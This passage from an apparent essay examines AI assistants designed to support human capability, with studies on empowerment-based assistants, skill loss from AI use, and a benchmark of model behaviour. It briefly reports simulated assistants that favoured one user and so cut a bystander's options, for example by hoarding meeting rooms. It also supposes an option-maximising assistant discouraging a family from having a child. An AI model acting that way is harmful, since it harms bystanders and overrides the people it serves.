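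Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the method work in more complicated settings. Their measure, effective empowerment, uses the actions a person tends to take instead of the mixture of actions that would give the highest empowerment. In the example where two of four actions lead to the same state, someone who picks all four equally often has 1.5 bits of effective empowerment, slightly below the maximum of 1.58. In a cooking game set in a cramped kitchen, their assistant helped its partner score 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant moved at random and 5 with the method from 2020. The partner was a program trained to imitate human players, not a real person.

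### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied empowerment to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. The programmer gains little influence by typing predictable code, so the assistant should write that code and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

To train the assistant, the researchers cut existing programs off at random points and had a language model estimate how likely each continuation was. They kept the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next three words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. Multiplied together in turn, these give 0.9, 0.81 and 0.405, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant learns to suggest two words and leave the third to the programmer. This method only roughly approximates empowerment, but it needs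 no ratings from users.

Eighteen people tried the empowerment assistant and an ordinary one with a cap on the length of its suggestions, for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. Of these participants, 78% said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. But it made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other, so each person accepted roughly 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other's. A developer who measured engagement by counting accepted suggestions would therefore have picked the assistant that most participants said they would enjoy less.

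The empowerment assistant's suggestions were also about half as long, which may explain some of the preference. All the tasks were short programming puzzles, and nobody tested whether the programmers learned anything. Beginners might learn less with this assistant, because they need to practise the routine code that experts are glad to skip.

### Where counting options goes wrong

Empowerment measures how many different futures a person can bring about, regardless of their value. A choice among 16 brands of soap can therefore score 4 bits, while the choice of whether to see one's children scores at most 1. The score also depends on how the developer divides the world into states. If the system treats all soap as the same, the choice of brand scores 0 bits.

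Valuable commitments often reduce people's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options might discourage them from having the child. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, more effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for how well people achieve their goals on average. But one assumption is that people's goals are spread evenly over possible states, whereas real people care a great deal about a few outcomes and hardly at all about most others.

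Helping one person can also reduce what others can do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated assistants to empower one user while a bystander pursued goals in the same space. Compared with an assistant not trained to favour the user, these assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the set-up. Its example is an AI scheduler that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, making it harder for everyone else to meet. Capability theorists would count those losses, but a developer who measures only its own users would miss them.

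### With the assistant or without it?

An assistant that carries out any request gives its user a lot of control for as long as it works. Suppose a woman can bring about eight different outcomes at work before she starts using the assistant, which is 3 bits of control. After a year, she can bring about sixteen with its help (4 bits) but only four without it (2 bits). She has gained one bit if we count the assistant as part of her situation, and lost one if we don't.

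There is more reason to test what people can do without an assistant than what they can see without their glasses. Assistants make mistakes, and a company can alter them, raise their price or withdraw them, whereas glasses are cheap and reliable, and their makers can't change them overnight. London and Heidari point out that relying on an AI system for something important makes a person vulnerable to its faults. Users may also need some skill to notice those faults, so losing that skill can harm even someone who always has the assistant. And an assistant can draft what the woman might tell her partner, but she still has to listen to his answer and decide what to do.

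Experiments show that people can perform much better with AI while becoming less able to work alone. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey as they practised maths. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints rather than answers (Knowledge at Wharton). The rest used their usual materials, such as the textbook.

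While practising, students with GPT Base got grades 48% higher than students with no AI, and those with GPT Tutor got grades 127% higher. When the students then worked without AI, those who had practised with GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had it, because they had relied on it too heavily. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but the 127% gain in practice did not lead to a comparable gain when students worked alone. Performance with an assistant is therefore a poor guide to learning, whether or not the assistant is well designed.

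People can also learn from AI help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, found that maths help written by ChatGPT raised scores by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people without help. It did at least as well as help written by human tutors.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and a randomly chosen half were allowed to ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could produce a full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

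The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people who worked alone had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not clearly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people working alone did not.

The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of them by how they used the assistant:

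| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
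| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored about as well as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Someone who wants to understand a tool may ask better questions and remember more of the answers, so we can't conclude that requiring everyone to ask about concepts would raise their scores to 65%.

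Both groups said they enjoyed the task, and those with AI found it easier. A developer who collected ratings at that point would have had little reason to suspect a problem. But people without AI reported learning more, so asking users what they learned might reveal some of what developers would miss by asking only about enjoyment.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what participants remembered a month later. They also earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged them to delegate. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents that do whole tasks, because their users don't even have to think about what to ask.

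### Experienced doctors

These experiments measured skills people were still acquiring. Evidence on whether AI erodes skills people already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study looked only at examinations done without the software, and the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

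Zhou is cautious about the result. The two groups of patients differed in sex and in how many had sedation, and adjusting for such differences may not remove them all. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find, and the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings reassuring. Whether experienced doctors lose skill by using AI is still uncertain.

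Even if the loss is real, doctors may do better overall with the software. In a review of 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. If AI adds 8 percentage points when it is available, and getting used to it takes away 6 points when it isn't, the software improves detection overall as long as doctors have it for more than about 43% of examinations. The threshold may be higher, because the Polish researchers suggest that part of AI's advantage in some trials may have come from a decline in the doctors' unassisted performance.

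A similar calculation could help a developer decide how much users' unassisted ability matters. It matters most for things people will often have to do alone, or that would be dangerous to get wrong if the assistant failed. It matters less where a backup is available, as when a hospital keeps a spare machine, but most people can't arrange a backup for everyday situations such as an argument at dinner.

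### How assistants treat learning

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested whether AI models support people's abilities and other aspects of their lives. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and used another AI model to score them on 809 measures. Some measures describe behaviour that benefits the user, such as helping a student reason towards their own solution, and others describe harmful behaviour.

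| | Showed the desirable behaviour | Avoided the undesirable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

Learning and skill development scored lowest in both columns. Models did relatively well on emotional support, creativity and privacy. This pattern would fit training on ratings of single conversations, but the benchmark doesn't show what caused the scores.

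In 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, most of the human experts agreed with the AI judge. The larger limitation is that the benchmark scores what models do without measuring whether real users learn or forget anything. Some users would also be right to want the behaviour that the benchmark penalises. A student who needs to understand fractions should usually get a hint, but a plumber pricing a job may just want the number.

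### What if users don't want to learn?

Many people want a task done and don't want to be taught. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, about 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In a later pilot with clearer warnings, about 25% still did. They were paid to finish the tasks, so this doesn't show that they would never want to learn. But if an assistant had insisted on teaching them, they would probably have switched to one that didn't.

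Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers analyse roughly 250,000 conversations with its assistant or its coding tool without reading them directly. A Stanford team found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, the person set the direction and the assistant helped. People varied in how much they understood or learned from the result, so someone can direct the work well and still learn little about how to do it.

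Delegation can increase what people are able to do, because no one has time to practise everything. London and Heidari give the example of small business owners who can't afford custom software and could use AI to build web pages and marketing material. A baker who does this gains a way to reach customers and loses no web design skill, since she had none. If it saves her five hours a week, she can spend them with her children or on improving her bread. But an apprentice web designer who delegated the same work might damage his career.

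A capability target therefore shouldn't reward teaching for its own sake. Whether the baker and the apprentice gain from the same help depends on what each wants to be able to do. A developer would have to ask them or infer it from what they have said, and would sometimes infer wrongly. People's plans also change, so the baker might decide in three years to sell websites and would then wish she had paid more attention.

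### Whose list?

Someone has to decide which abilities count, and a company that chooses them for hundreds of millions of users has neither Nussbaum's philosophical argument nor Sen's public discussion to justify its choice. A list that emphasises independence may suit a student who has just left home but offend a family in which grandparents expect relatives to do things for them.

Nussbaum's partial answer is that governments should secure capabilities but leave people free not to use them, just as someone with plenty of food is free to fast. A company could likewise make learning easy without requiring it, which would avoid much of the paternalism that worries critics of wellbeing targets.

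Skills make this answer harder to apply, because people keep them only by using them. Unlike someone who is fasting, who can eat tomorrow, someone who hasn't spoken French for ten years can't simply decide to speak it well tonight. An assistant might have to encourage regular practice to protect the ability. It may be fairest to warn people when a skill they said they cared about seems to be slipping, and let them decide whether to act.

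The other targets also favour some values over others. A developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings, for example, gives a user's opinion at the time more weight than their opinion months later. The choice of which abilities to count is still just as controversial, but a developer can't avoid making value judgements by going back to ratings.

A measure of capability can also become less informative once developers optimise for it. An assistant trained to raise quiz scores may just teach people to pass quizzes. It would help to test people on unfamiliar problems and to check whether they can manage real tasks without the assistant. These tests take users' time, and they work much better for coding than for friendship or practical judgment.

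### Does the value of an ability outlast the pleasure?

People probably get used to new abilities as they do to other improvements. A man who learns to read at forty may be delighted for a month and hardly think about it a year later, but he can still read the instructions on his daughter's medicine. In the simple model of adaptation, his satisfaction returns to zero because his expectations have caught up, while the quality of his situation stays high. A measure of what he can do tracks that quality.

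A hedonist would count his lasting ability to read only if it led to better feelings, for example by helping him avoid a dangerous mistake. On an objective list theory, the ability can be good for him in itself, and on a desire theory it benefits him if he still wants to be able to read. Loewenstein and Ubel's patients valued health even when they were happy without it, which suggests that many people care about more than how they feel.

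Abilities may also give pleasure for longer than possessions, because a reader can keep finding new books, whereas a roof stays the same. This would fit the evidence that variety slows satiation, but none of the skill experiments tracked enjoyment for long enough to test it.

Self-ratings of capability are also subject to adaptation, because a programmer whose standards rise as she learns may rate herself lower. The fall in self-rated capability among Claude users might therefore reflect higher standards rather than weaker skills, and only a test of what they can do could distinguish between these explanations.

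Adaptation can also hide losses. A man whose assistant writes all his letters may lose his writing skill so gradually that he never minds. A writing test would still detect the decline, but he would have to decide whether it was worth reversing.
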